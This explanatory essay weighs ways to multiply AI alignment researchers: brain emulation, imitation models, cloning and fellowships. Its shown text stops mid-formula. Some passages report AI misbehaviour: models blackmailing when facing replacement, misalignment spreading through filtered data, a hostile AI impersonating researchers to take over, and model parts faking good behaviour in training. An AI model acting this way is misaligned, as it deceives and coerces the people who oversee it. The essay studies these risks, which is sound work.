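# Multiplying human researchers for AI alignment: copying, emulation, imitation and the alternatives

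## What it would mean to multiply a researcher

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what people intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes testing models for dangerous abilities, designing ways to contain models that nobody fully trusts, and writing policy.

Much alignment research is experimental. Newcomers on a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic put 16 leading AI models into simulated companies, where the models could send email and read sensitive information. Models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. In another project, a model that favoured owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. Misaligned behaviour spread the same way, even after the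 data was rigorously filtered, but only between models built on the same base model. Other researchers work mainly on theory and look for methods that would work at any level of AI capability.

People in the field disagree about what counts as alignment research, which affects how many alignment researchers they count. Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) wrote in *PSA*, a short post on the online forum LessWrong, that very few people work directly on aligning superintelligent systems. They listed one research centre, parts of Google DeepMind, a newly announced organisation and some scattered academics and independents. They said everyone else does indirect work, such as evaluating capabilities or assessing risks. A commenter replied that making present models more honest, or learning how they generalise from their training, is also alignment work, and guessed that a few hundred people do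 it. The looser definition seems better for judging research capacity, meaning the amount of useful research a field can do in a given time, because a capable researcher could take up either kind of work.

A few hundred researchers is a small number for a problem this size. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Ryan Kidd (2023) argued that the field should pursue many more lines of research at once, but that it has too few people able to lead them. If such people are scarce and slow to train, copying the ones who already exist looks attractive.

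### Four things one could copy

Multiplying a researcher can mean very different things: copying their brain state, their outward behaviour, their genome, or only their skills.

Whole brain emulation copies the brain state. An emulation is a program that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Making one is also called "uploading". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds that an emulation must produce the same outputs as the brain through the same internal chain of causes, at whatever level of biological detail its makers have chosen. The report uses "simulation" for a program that matches the outputs by some other means.

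An imitation model falls on the simulation side of that line. It is an AI model that learns to produce what a particular person would write or do, using records of that person rather than a brain scan. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the author's style and stated opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The imitation falls short because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and a working researcher leaves behind much more than a diary, including papers, code and years of messages. But the predicted weakness would still matter, because research consists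 largely of questions that the record does not answer.

A genetic clone is a person born with the same genome as someone else, like an identical twin born decades later. The clone has none of the original's memories or training, so whatever made the original good at research must either be inherited through the genes or learnt again.

The ordinary way to multiply researchers is to train more people. Training passes on only skills, though with a good mentor these include more than technique. Kidd describes mentorship as a sort of download, in which the junior researcher takes on the mentor's picture of the problem, including knowledge the mentor has never put into words. He advises junior researchers to "download, but don't defer", because newcomers who criticise what they inherit are useful to the field. Mentorship is therefore a weak form of copying people that is already under way. The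 more exotic proposals have to work better than mentorship, and better than AI systems that do alignment research without copying anybody.

### Five measures, and the difference between fast and many

We can compare ways of multiplying a researcher by several measures. The date of availability is when a researcher of a given kind could start work. Speed is how fast it thinks relative to a living person. Fidelity is how closely it matches the original, in values as well as ability. The number of copies is how many could work at the same time.

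The remaining measure is cost per hour of human-equivalent work, which differs from cost per clock hour if an emulation runs at a different speed from a person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a LessWrong memo by djbinder (2026), estimates that one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, at up to about five times human speed. If that price covers an hour at top speed, an hour's worth of human thinking costs $4,000 to $16,000. That is still tens to hundreds of times what a person costs, by the memo's estimate.

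Faster researchers and additional researchers both provide more hours of thought, but only speed shortens a project's serial time, the time taken by steps that must come one after another. Suppose a line of research would take one person ten years because every step depends on the one before. One mind running five times faster would finish it in two years. Five minds working in parallel at normal speed would still need ten, though they could pursue four other lines in the meantime.

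Kidd's case for more parallel work starts from this worry that existing teams may not have enough serial time left if powerful AI comes soon. Starting more teams raises the odds that one of them has picked an approach that works quickly, though it gives no team more time. Kidd also recommends approaches that would fail for different reasons, which raises the odds further. How much researchers can achieve by working in parallel is a separate question from how many of them one can make.

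### The baseline: training more people

In the best recent count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. (Two people at half time make one full-time equivalent.) The figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. A curve fitted to the technical numbers since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year, which would double the technical field in a little under four years. Taken at face value, the estimates show slightly faster growth over the last three years.

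These numbers are rough. McAleese looked at the team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work of about 70 technical organisations and made what he calls an intuitive guess for each. One reader found an organisation entered twice. Another noticed that his revisions to past years had all gone upwards, and suggested that the current count is therefore 50% to 100% too low. McAleese attributed part of the revision to including more organisations and to using a simpler model, which assigns each organisation its present size for every year of its existence. That model would inflate the early years and so understate growth. Between 600 and 1,200 people probably did technical safety work in 2025, with a minority of them doing alignment research in a strict sense.

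A newer count, from Parmy Olson's (2026) March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, covers only the big developers. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson found roughly 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4%, with no stated definition of safety work. The gap between safety and capabilities research may also be widening, since a commenter on McAleese's count estimated, from company headcounts and the rate of machine learning publications, that research on making AI more capable is growing by 30% to 40% a year.

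Bringing one more person into the field is fairly cheap. MATS, the fellowship where Kidd works, pairs people with established researchers for 12 weeks. Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow in 2026 at $40,800. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS (2026) advertised a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals and up to $16,000 a month of computing on the technical tracks. A fellow who used the whole computing allowance would spend about $44,000 on that alone, so Kidd's estimate is probably low for the projects that use the most computing.

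Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists the stipend as $3,850 a week. The stipend and computing together come to roughly $125,000 per fellow, not counting the mentor's time. At 40 hours a week, the two stipends are about $37 and $96 an hour, and computing can add around $90 an hour to either. Experienced researchers presumably cost more.

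Those three or four months are also only the last part of a fellow's training. Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate or experience in machine learning, but its successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics, computer science and similar subjects, so somebody else has already paid for years of their education.

There are plenty of candidates. In an analysis of its own selection process, MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026 and about 120 received offers. It also reports roughly 100 mentors per cohort, close to one for every fellow.

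Kidd reports that 80% of those who finished MATS before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% have founded a safety organisation or team. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also found about 80% still in the field, among 647 people from nine fellowships. Clay warns that this figure is only indicative, because the data covers people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn and he judged by eye who counted as working in safety. He also estimated that 4.5% had taken jobs outside the safety teams at leading AI companies. More than 65% of Anthropic's roughly 200 fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past cohorts joined the company to work on safety full-time.

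These results are good, but most are self-reported by the programmes, and they don't show how many graduates would have entered the field anyway. In a voluntary MATS survey of 123 former fellows, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, and 21 with providing a reference from their mentor. A stronger résumé and a reference help a person get hired, which is different from producing a new researcher.

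### Why leads are scarcer than contributors

A research contributor can run experiments and build tools within someone else's agenda. A research lead decides what is worth studying, notices when a line of work has stopped mattering, and directs other people. Kidd thinks contributors are relatively easy to train or hire. Machine learning engineering courses can expand by hiring more tutors, who are abundant, without taking time from the few alignment researchers. Contributors also don't need to share the field's aims as closely as leads do, so there are more candidates.

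Leads are harder to find because of the nature of the subject. Kidd argues that alignment has little "ground truth" compared with most sciences, because an experiment seldom shows clearly that a whole approach is right or wrong. A lead therefore needs their own detailed view of how AI could go wrong and how the research would help, and has to revise it whenever a new kind of AI system appears. Much of the work that is ready to start could also make AI more capable, so someone must weigh that risk against the benefit to alignment.

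Kidd's evidence is a handful of cases. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, shrank partly because it could not find or train more research managers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had stopped hiring long before, then took on five people as soon as one particular researcher joined. Kidd says that contributors affect how fast a project moves, while leads determine how many projects can run in parallel.

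Later interviews gave similar results. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found that many talented juniors want to enter the field, but each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number before quality drops. Organisations respond by hiring people who need almost no supervision, so juniors have trouble finding anyone to learn from. The skill interviewees found most essential and hardest to cultivate was "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions and assess a project without constant guidance. A three-month fellowship is often too short even to tell who has it.

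AI tools seem to be sharpening the divide. Experienced engineers catch bad design in AI-written code, while juniors often accept it, and the organisations Teichman spoke to expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. An earlier MATS report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, found in 2024 that the large AI companies mostly wanted experienced "Iterators", who get through experiments quickly. By late 2025 Iterators were still in demand, but most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new research agendas, to become more valuable within two years.

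Teichman's diagnosis calls for some caution, because he describes his work as a synthesis of impressions, and MATS has a stake in the diagnosis since it exists to widen this pipeline. He also came across larger organisations that had room for more people but could not hire them because of internal headcount limits, and more research leads would not remove those limits. Still, the near one-to-one ratio of mentors to fellows fits his diagnosis well. As a crude estimate, if one MATS graduate in ten founds an organisation or team, each founder costs about $400,000 in fellowship places, assuming that additional fellows do as well as earlier ones and that none of the founders would have done it without MATS. Not every founder is a good research lead, and some good leads never found anything, but a scheme for copying researchers has to compete with a cost of roughly that size.

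The table compares the four routes. The emulation figures come from djbinder, who assumes that each emulation runs on hardware equivalent to 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip.

| Route | Date of availability | Cost per hour of human-equivalent work | Speed | Fidelity to the original | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Mid-2040s at the earliest without AGI (AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people) | $4,000–16,000 at top speed | Up to about 5 times human | Brain state; closeness in practice unknown | Limited by chips; total unknown |
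| Imitation model | Unknown for research-level work | Unknown | Unknown for research-level work | Outward behaviour; unknown on new problems | Limited by chips; total unknown |
| Genetic clone | Unknown, plus about two decades to grow up | Unknown | Human | Genome only | Unknown |
| Ordinary training | Now; 3–4 months for a fellowship, unknown for a lead | About $37–96 in stipend, up to about $90 more in computing; unknown for a lead | Human | Skills only | About 120 fellows per MATS cohort; number of new leads unknown |

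## The case for uploading alignment researchers

The idea that emulations should come before AGI for safety reasons dates back to at least 2009. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Anna Salamon reports an informal poll, taken that year, of workshop participants at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer transition to AGI. People who choose to attend such a workshop are not a neutral sample, but the view was evidently common among those who took AGI seriously early on.

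### Emulation as a stepping stone

Salamon made the fuller argument in a talk she prepared with Carl Shulman and gave at the AGI-11 conference in August 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both worked at the time, released the transcript in January 2014 (MIRI 2014).

Salamon's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* starts with the reasons AGI could change the world very quickly. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a software mind and speed it up by moving it to faster machines. Copies of one mind may also cooperate more easily than separate people do, and an AI as good at research as its designers could improve itself. Salamon thought this was dangerous because most ways of rearranging the world on a large scale would kill us, and an AI's values could differ from ours far more than any animal's do.

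An emulation would have most of the same powers. Salamon argued for building one anyway because we would know roughly what we were getting. The copy would have a particular person's goals, and because psychologists already know a good deal about people, its makers could choose candidates carefully and design institutions for them in advance. But she said only that emulations would "maybe" care about our survival, and she illustrated the downside of human values with a picture of marching soldiers.

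She and Shulman did not expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it sooner, so that world would end either in AGI or in some permanent halt to research. It could also go wrong if a dictator kept restoring emulations from a saved copy to hold their goals fixed, or if a clan of copies of one person took over. Salamon and Shulman judged the idea by whether passing through this unstable period would make a good outcome more likely, and they thought it probably would.

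Their most striking reason is that emulations could give the leader in a race to build AGI more time to work on safety. In such a race, everyone is tempted to give up safety for speed. Salamon pointed out that the United States built a nuclear bomb four years before any other country. If a country with a similar lead got emulations first, and had enough hardware to run them at a thousand times human speed, they could do four thousand years of thinking about safety in those four years.

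She also argued that emulations would be better placed than we are to supervise AI experiments. Faster computers speed up AI programs but not the people watching them. Emulations would speed up too, so the computers would not seem any faster to them. They would also have more time to think per unit of computing power. Her earlier abstract suggests that this would favour understanding an AI design deeply over getting results by brute force.

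Salamon was least certain about whether emulation could come first. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. Progress in all three would also help people build brain-like AI, so funding emulation might make AGI arrive sooner. She concluded that speeding up brain research as a step toward AGI was at least worth investigating.

A year later, Shulman (2012) suggested in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that the first useful emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom their makers had gradually altered to work better, rather than faithful copies of carefully chosen people. A company or state that waited for trustworthy emulations would risk losing an enormous advantage to a rival that did not. Shulman proposed that untrusted emulations, supervised by humans, do the research needed to make better ones.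 He accepted that supervision would slow them down, because they would often have to wait for a human, but he still expected large gains.

### Davidad's plan for uploads before 2040

Most people who discussed emulation used to assume it was a long way off, while AGI might come early or late. By 2023 many people expected AGI much sooner, and some of them wondered whether a large effort could achieve emulation first. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a two-day meeting of thirty researchers in Oxfordshire that May to consider the question. The organisers thought the strategy could work if AGI was not extremely close, a concerted effort could speed up emulation significantly, and the hurry did not create other risks or ethical problems.

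David Dalrymple, better known as davidad, was then a researcher at Oxford. He had moved from AI to neuroscience about a decade earlier to try to upload a worm. At the workshop he presented what he called the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The plan was to slice up a preserved brain, image it in great detail and use experiments on living tissue to work out how to make the result run. The microscopes alone would cost more than $100 billion.

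*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue from that November, discussed the plan at greater length. Its organiser, who posts as jacobjacob, invited davidad, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, and Anders Sandberg, who had co-written the standard technical roadmap for emulation in 2008. The organiser thought the proposal was "huge if true" and that surprisingly few people knew about it. He described uploading existing researchers and running them faster as a third option, besides slowing AI down or making alignment research progress faster than the rest of AI.

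Unlike the usual ways of making alignment progress faster, uploading doesn't require anyone to find better researchers or better methods. The organiser compared it with OpenAI's plan at the time to build an automated alignment scientist, and thought uploading had one large advantage, which is that we have more reason to trust a mind that began as a human being than to trust a language model.

### The argument, premise by premise

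Put together, the case for uploading alignment researchers before anyone builds AGI rests on four premises:

1. Human values come with the brain. An emulation of a decent person would care about roughly what that person cares about.
2. Copies are cheap once one exists.
3. Copies can run much faster than people.
4. Time is what alignment lacks. Researchers like the ones we have could solve the problem if they had long enough.

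**Human values come with the brain.** The Foresight workshop relied most on this claim. Its report describes emulations as human-aligned because they derive directly from human brains. Wei Dai put a similar argument to davidad in the comments on *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience* (davidad, 2012). He wrote that nearly every approach to AGI would probably miss human values, and that emulation was one of the few exceptions because emulations would be "just faster humans", though with more dangerous tools for building an AGI.

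In the 2023 dialogue, the organiser asked whether, instead of emulating the brain, one could train a large AI model to predict a person's brain activity, as language models predict text. Thiergart said this would give less reason to expect human values, since a system can match a brain's inputs and outputs while working quite differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in new situations. Davidad agreed, arguing that a model's predictions from brain activity alone are guesses about how the pattern continues, whereas someone who has captured the physical structure that causes the activity can work out what will happen next. Sandberg added that when human minds go wrong, they usually do so in ways we recognise. He thought that if the project came close to success, experimenters could check whether an emulation's responses had the same causes as a living brain's.

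This is a good argument for accurate emulations, but it gives much less support to the damaged and altered ones that Shulman thought might come first. It also assumes that the person was trustworthy and would remain so after living as software at high speed.

**An upload would be easy to copy once it existed.** Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the term "digital people" on his blog Cold Takes in 2021, relied on this point and on speed. He argued that we could copy digital people as easily as we copy software today, and that this matters far more than the digital immortality that fiction usually dwells on. This is attractive for alignment because the field could copy the people who are hardest to train. It is short of research leads, and a hundred copies of a good one could in principle lead a hundred projects.

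Salamon thought copying would also allow tests that are impossible with ordinary staff. One could start the same person repeatedly from the same saved state, see how they behave in a given role, and build an organisation of people whose behaviour is predictable. She conceded that moral objections might rule this out.

Copying an emulation is cheap, but each running copy needs its own hardware, and creating the first one requires an extremely expensive scan. At the Foresight workshop, Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, argued that emulation makes economic sense only if it costs no more in total than AGI. Governments or donors could pay more for the sake of safety, but companies would have little reason to.

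**Copies can run fast.** Salamon spoke of speeds a hundred or a thousand times human, if there was a lot of spare hardware, and Shulman supposed that hardware a hundred times better would let emulations work a hundred times faster. Neither derived these figures from a model of the brain, and the amount of thinking copies could do depends on them. djbinder's memo puts the maximum at about five times human speed. At that speed, Salamon's four-year lead would give twenty years of thinking, compared with four thousand at a thousand times human speed. Twenty years would still be valuable to a field that is about that old.

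**The case assumes that what alignment lacks is time.** I don't think we should be confident in this premise, and davidad himself stopped supporting the plan over it.

 

In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad wrote that he thought even a perfect emulation, able to learn as people do, would not save the world, and that this was part of why he was not pursuing uploading. Another commenter guessed that ordinary alignment researchers given a hundred years would settle on a plausible-sounding non-solution and everyone would die, but had more hope for uploads whose intelligence had been enhanced. A third thought a hundred years would probably be enough if alignment is solvable at all.

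They disagreed about whether the field can recognise a right answer. More time lets researchers discard their mistakes if they can tell good alignment work from bad, but otherwise it mostly gives them longer to become attached to a mistake. Few experiments in alignment clearly show whether a whole approach works, which is some reason to side with the pessimist, though a century would also give researchers time to look for better tests.

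Extra time is also of little use to a mind that cannot learn. Davidad said that every uploading process he knew of would probably produce an emulation unable to learn or form memories. The organiser guessed that such a copy could still do some hard things, giving the example of a mathematics olympiad medallist uploaded on the way into the exam. A commenter replied that the medallist had done much of the work in the weeks and months of practice beforehand. The commenter added that a copy of the physicist Edward Witten that could not learn would know far more string theory than GPT-4, then a leading AI model, but could not write groundbreaking papers as Witten does, because those depend on building new knowledge on top of old.

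Davidad said that forgetful emulations would still be enough for the work if factored cognition is true, but he was very unsure whether it is. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that one can break hard intellectual work into small pieces, each of which a mind can do without remembering the others.

A sceptical commenter raised a more practical objection. The world is not going to adopt the one completely effective safety measure we already know, which is not to build powerful AGI, so there is little reason to expect it to adopt whatever the emulations came up with. The best reply is probably that people would have to give up much less to build AGI safely than to not build it at all. But developers might still ignore a method that was slow or expensive.

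### Helping without solving alignment

Emulations might reduce the danger from AI even if they never solved alignment. If emulations became cheap to run, digital people could check an AI system's decisions much more often than biological people could. A society that included fast digital people would be less outmatched by a hostile AI. It would probably also guard its large computers better, because it would have had to learn to deal with criminals who think quickly and copy themselves. And companies that could hire digital people would have somewhat less reason to build AGI.

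The last of these is the weakest. AGI would need no rest and could be designed for its work from the start, so the incentive to build it would remain strong, and an economy full of digital workers would have more money to spend on it. Still, Daniel Eth compared the safety of three routes to AGI in a 2017 paper and also favoured getting emulation before AGI built from scratch. His third route was AGI based loosely on the brain, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier called the least safe of the three. That is a problem for anyone who wants to fund emulation, because the same neuroscience leads to both.

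All of these benefits depend on emulation arriving in time. Davidad's talk on uploading assumed that AGI was ten years away, arriving in about 2033, but he hoped for uploads before 2040. At the same workshop, Thiergart said she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. In 2011, Salamon had mentioned a possible way around this problem, in which a limited and partly controlled AGI could help build emulations, which would then design a more advanced AGI. But developers would first have to trust the limited AGI, which is much of the problem emulations were meant to solve.

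### The optimistic sum

Suppose that ten excellent alignment researchers agree to a scan, that all ten emulations work, and that each runs as a hundred copies at ten times human speed:

10 people × 100 copies × 10 times human speed = 10,000 researcher-years per calendar year

That is roughly eight to seventeen times the work of everyone who did technical AI safety research in 2025. Each copy would also do ten years of serial work in one calendar year.

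The figure is an upper bound for those assumptions. At five times human speed, the total falls to 5,000 researcher-years. These would cost $40 billion to $160 billion, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and the $4,000 to $16,000 an hour implied by djbinder's memo. Ten volunteers may also be hard to find, because scanning would probably destroy the brain and they would have to come from the small group who are good at alignment research. One commenter on the dialogue expected mainly fanatics to volunteer, while others pointed to astronauts, mountaineers and people who were already dying.

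A hundred copies of one researcher would be less productive than a hundred different people, because they would start with the same ideas and blind spots. They would have to coordinate, and would often have to wait for experiments, which don't run faster when the researcher thinks faster. If people didn't fully trust them, they would have to wait for human supervisors too. The largest loss would come if the copies couldn't learn, which could remove most of the value of any project that takes longer than a few hours. The approach would also produce no research until the first emulation works.

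### Davidad's change of mind

Davidad has since moved much further from the plan. In 2012 he wrote that he was not worried about AI risk, a comment he later retracted. By January 2026 he was tempted to take back the retraction. Vals and davidad discuss his reasons in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. He thinks language models learn much about human values from human writing, and that the best of them now understand enough for further self-improvement to make them better rather than worse. He put the remaining risk at 5% to 8%, which he still considered unacceptable, but he favoured faster self-improvement over a pause. His reason was that openly available models were already close to dangerous capabilities, and the world would need well-behaved AI systems to defend against them.

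By July he had left his post running an AI safety programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, and had lowered his estimate of the risk to under 5%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). He said that automated alignment research seemed within reach that year, so it was no longer critical for humans to do the work. He would still like to be uploaded, and expects to be among the first, once a superintelligence has developed the technology. Salamon and Shulman proposed the opposite order, with uploading before superintelligence.

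Davidad's new view removes much of the reason for copying a brain. If a language model can pick up good enough values from books, nobody needs to scan a person to get them. Vals was not convinced, and pointed out that many users still reported the best models lying or causing mistakes. Davidad's evidence comes largely from long conversations with the models, and he describes it as so personal that he cannot transfer it to anyone else, which makes it a poor reason for other people to give up on uploading. His objections from 2023, that the emulations would probably be unable to learn and that faster researchers might not be enough, do not depend on trusting language models.

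## The case for imitating researchers with AI models

Building an imitation model doesn't require a brain scan. In the simplest version of the plan, someone collects all of a researcher's papers, forum posts and messages, then fine-tunes the best available language model on them, which means training it further on that narrower set of text. They repeat this whenever a better language model comes out. People can consult the model at any hour, and running a thousand copies at once requires only more chips.

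Even a rough imitation of a researcher could help junior researchers look for holes in a containment plan, or in their own proposed solutions to alignment, before they take up a scarce mentor's time. But to multiply a researcher, the model would have to produce good ideas that the imitated researcher has not had yet. People who have thought about imitating researchers this way disagree about whether a model could do that safely, or at all.

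### Asking for a post from 2050

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, called imitation easily the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". He argues that a model that accurately imitates alignment researchers will do no worse than they would have done, and may do better because it can run faster than real time. The training goal is also about as well aimed as the researchers themselves, who have flaws but were going to do the work anyway. His argument makes the large assumption that training produces a model that imitates and has no other aims.

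He argues that simulating a researcher differs from predicting what the researcher will publish. A simulation, ideally an upload, would let the researcher work for decades somewhere safe and quiet. But people usually have in mind asking a language model for, say, a post that Wentworth will write in 2050. The goal is to get results that nobody has found yet, so the model has to go far beyond its training data. But a model that predicts 2050 well will also account for what else may have happened by then. If AGI will probably have taken over the world, the most likely text under Wentworth's name is something a hostile AI wrote while pretending to be him, and that AI would write whatever helped it take over.

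Suppose, for example, that the model assigns a 1 in 32 chance to humanity surviving AGI. Wentworth keeps posting if we survive, and a hostile AI posts in his name in half of the other futures. Only about 6% of the posts under his name from 2050 would then be genuine. Asking for a post from next year is much safer because there is less time for things to go wrong, but the post will contain less that is new.

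Wentworth measures how much help humanity needs in bits:

bits = log₂(1/p)

Here p is the chance of success the model already predicts. Each bit is one doubling of our starting odds, so a chance of 1 in 32 leaves us 5 bits short, and one in a million leaves us about 20 bits short. Wentworth argues that imitation can supply only a limited number of bits, so it works mainly when we were already fairly likely to survive.

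Wentworth argues that asking only about futures in which no AI takes over doesn't get around this, because a prompt can only select among the futures the model considers possible, whereas the designers of a simulation choose the researcher's world themselves. Selection works badly when survival is very unlikely. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is one in a million, most of the futures that avoid it will do so through something equally strange, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid, and hardly any will contain researchers working in peace. Editing the model's internals might move the researcher into a chosen world. Simpler edits of this kind had had some early success, but Wentworth did not think the methods were ready for anything so complicated.

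He still thought that someone with a human-level model, no better plan and no way to delay its release should ask it for alignment research. He thought they should start with research from the near future and check each result for warnings before asking for anything later.

One commenter replied that an unlikely world can still be easy to imagine. Any particular year of daily weather is extremely improbable, yet a model can easily describe it. So one could specify weather that is plausible on each day but shifts voter turnout towards politicians who want very strict regulation of AI. The commenter conceded that the model might infer that a powerful AI was controlling the weather. It would also be hard to know which weather to ask for. Still, the example shows that the bits formula measures how improbable a future is, which is only loosely related to how well a model can predict it.

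Another commenter noted that the model's answers will affect the future it is predicting. The commenter argued that if consulting the model doubles the chance of success, the only self-consistent prediction is success. However, certain failure is also self-consistent, since twice zero is zero. Wentworth said he had left this complication out on purpose.

The most useful reply to Wentworth's worry about hostile text is to keep the simulated researcher in the present. The researcher wakes up on the same day over and over, with a written record of all their earlier work but no memory of doing it. The simulated date never runs far ahead of the real one, so a hostile AI has little time to appear, and the operators can occasionally ask the real researcher the same question to check that the imitation is still accurate. This answers most of the worry, though some danger remains if a takeover could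 happen during that one day. The drawback is that the researcher has to put everything they learn into notes they can understand the next morning.

### Researchers who consult their own copies

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) described a way to get a lot out of short stretches of imitated work. In his thought experiment, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano named this arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and considered it the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgement.

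If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, nobody ever does any work. A commenter explained that he can avoid this by splitting questions into smaller ones. Suppose Hugh can't prove a theorem but sees that it would follow from three smaller results. He asks a different copy of himself for each result. The copy who receives the first may split it again, until some copy gets a question small enough to answer directly. Each copy then returns its answer to the one who asked.

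Nobody can build the perfect version, but researchers can approximate it with ordinary machine learning. They would train a model to predict what Hugh says when he works alone, then train a second model to predict what he says when he can consult the first, and repeat this as many times as resources allow.

When asked what ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten questions, Christiano guessed that they might get from no calculus to general relativity. Such a tree would take about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million person-years, but only about ten days of serial time at human speed if everyone asked all their questions at once. The questioner doubted this because one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. That is a strong objection, since the person at the top must understand the answers that come back. The scheme depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis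 davidad would also have needed for emulations that cannot form memories.

Christiano acknowledged that the scheme's trained version can't be more capable than the prediction algorithm behind it, and he suspected that it would be less capable. A commenter also worried that an answer could brainwash whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If the questions don't keep getting smaller, a system that returned only that answer would fit the definition of HCH. Christiano agreed that someone would have to rule out bad solutions, and that he would not count on a training method to avoid them by itself.

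### Whether an imitation can learn

Both the repeated day and the tree of copies use written messages in place of learning. Steven Byrnes (2026) argued in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that this would not be enough. He thinks language models can imitate "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory. But he argues that they can't imitate the process by which Joe changes during that month, at least not well enough to continue it for years in a field that does not exist yet.

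Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns to play an Atari game over a million rounds by adjusting its internal settings, or weights. Suppose we train a network like a language model to predict the program's moves throughout, then freeze the network. It may copy the program's play at any stage it has seen. To copy the next stage, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the program's weights without changing its own. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what a learning process does next is to run it.

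As a test, Byrnes proposed removing every trace of linear algebra from a model's training data, then giving the trained model some linear algebra textbooks to consult. He predicts that it would fail at hard problems that go beyond the books, however many notes it made, because its weights would be the same each time it reread them, whereas a human student would return to her notes after weeks of learning.

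Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes proposed it, and one commenter gave good reasons to doubt the prediction. A model can write down an explanation of a new concept and build on it later, and further training could teach the model to write explanations it can use well. The commenter also thought that automating AI research might not require many new concepts, since models already know the relevant fields. If that is also true of alignment research, an imitation that learns little could still contribute a lot.

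Byrnes leaves open the possibility that language models could become extremely capable, since one can always add a training method that keeps updating the weights. But the result would no longer be a pure imitation, and it might lose its faithfulness to the person, which was the main reason to trust it. Suppose we train a program to play Pac-Man by copying people who were kind to the ghosts, then train it further by rewarding high scores. It will soon stop being kind to the ghosts.

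### Is a pure imitation safe?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2025) argues that an AI trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No one has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did. An AI that took over and allowed our extinction would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Because training pushes the model towards being indistinguishable from people, it makes such a catastrophe less likely.

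Nobody has ever had the opportunity to take total control, though, so the training data doesn't show what people would do if they had it. Some would surely take it and rule over everyone else. The argument is better evidence that an imitation wouldn't acquire such power than that it would use the power well.

Most objections are that something other than an imitation could develop inside the model. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger pointed out that human decisions come from planning, so a good imitator of decisions should contain a planner. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the objection, training may find the rule "achieve this goal as well as possible" because it is simpler than "achieve this goal as a person would". They reply that no human has ever planned optimally in that sense, and that a model clever enough to take over the world should be able to distinguish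 optimal planning from human planning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, raised an older objection. He argues that a model must choose what to think about in order to predict very well, so it may contain a part that pursues accuracy as a goal, and that part could seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would have no reason to model any effects on the outside world, because its choices have only ever changed the calculation it belongs to and its task ends when that calculation does.

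Cohen and Hutter find it harder to dismiss deception, in which a part of the model with its own aims behaves well during training to survive until the model is deployed. They reply that this part would contribute nothing during training except to approve whatever the imitating part produced. Training would tend to replace it with something that always approves, or put its neurons to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how engineers build future models.

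Even if they are right, their conclusion covers only pure imitation. Developers usually train a language model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results, with a penalty for straying too far from the original predictions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail to restrain an advanced system. In a new situation, an ideal imitator must give some probability to actions the person would never take, because it has not seen enough to rule them out. A system that seeks reward can then choose those actions with little penalty.

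The theorem says that when something unprecedented happens, there is a way of behaving that earns nearly the maximum reward and has a penalty smaller than

[d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / log 2

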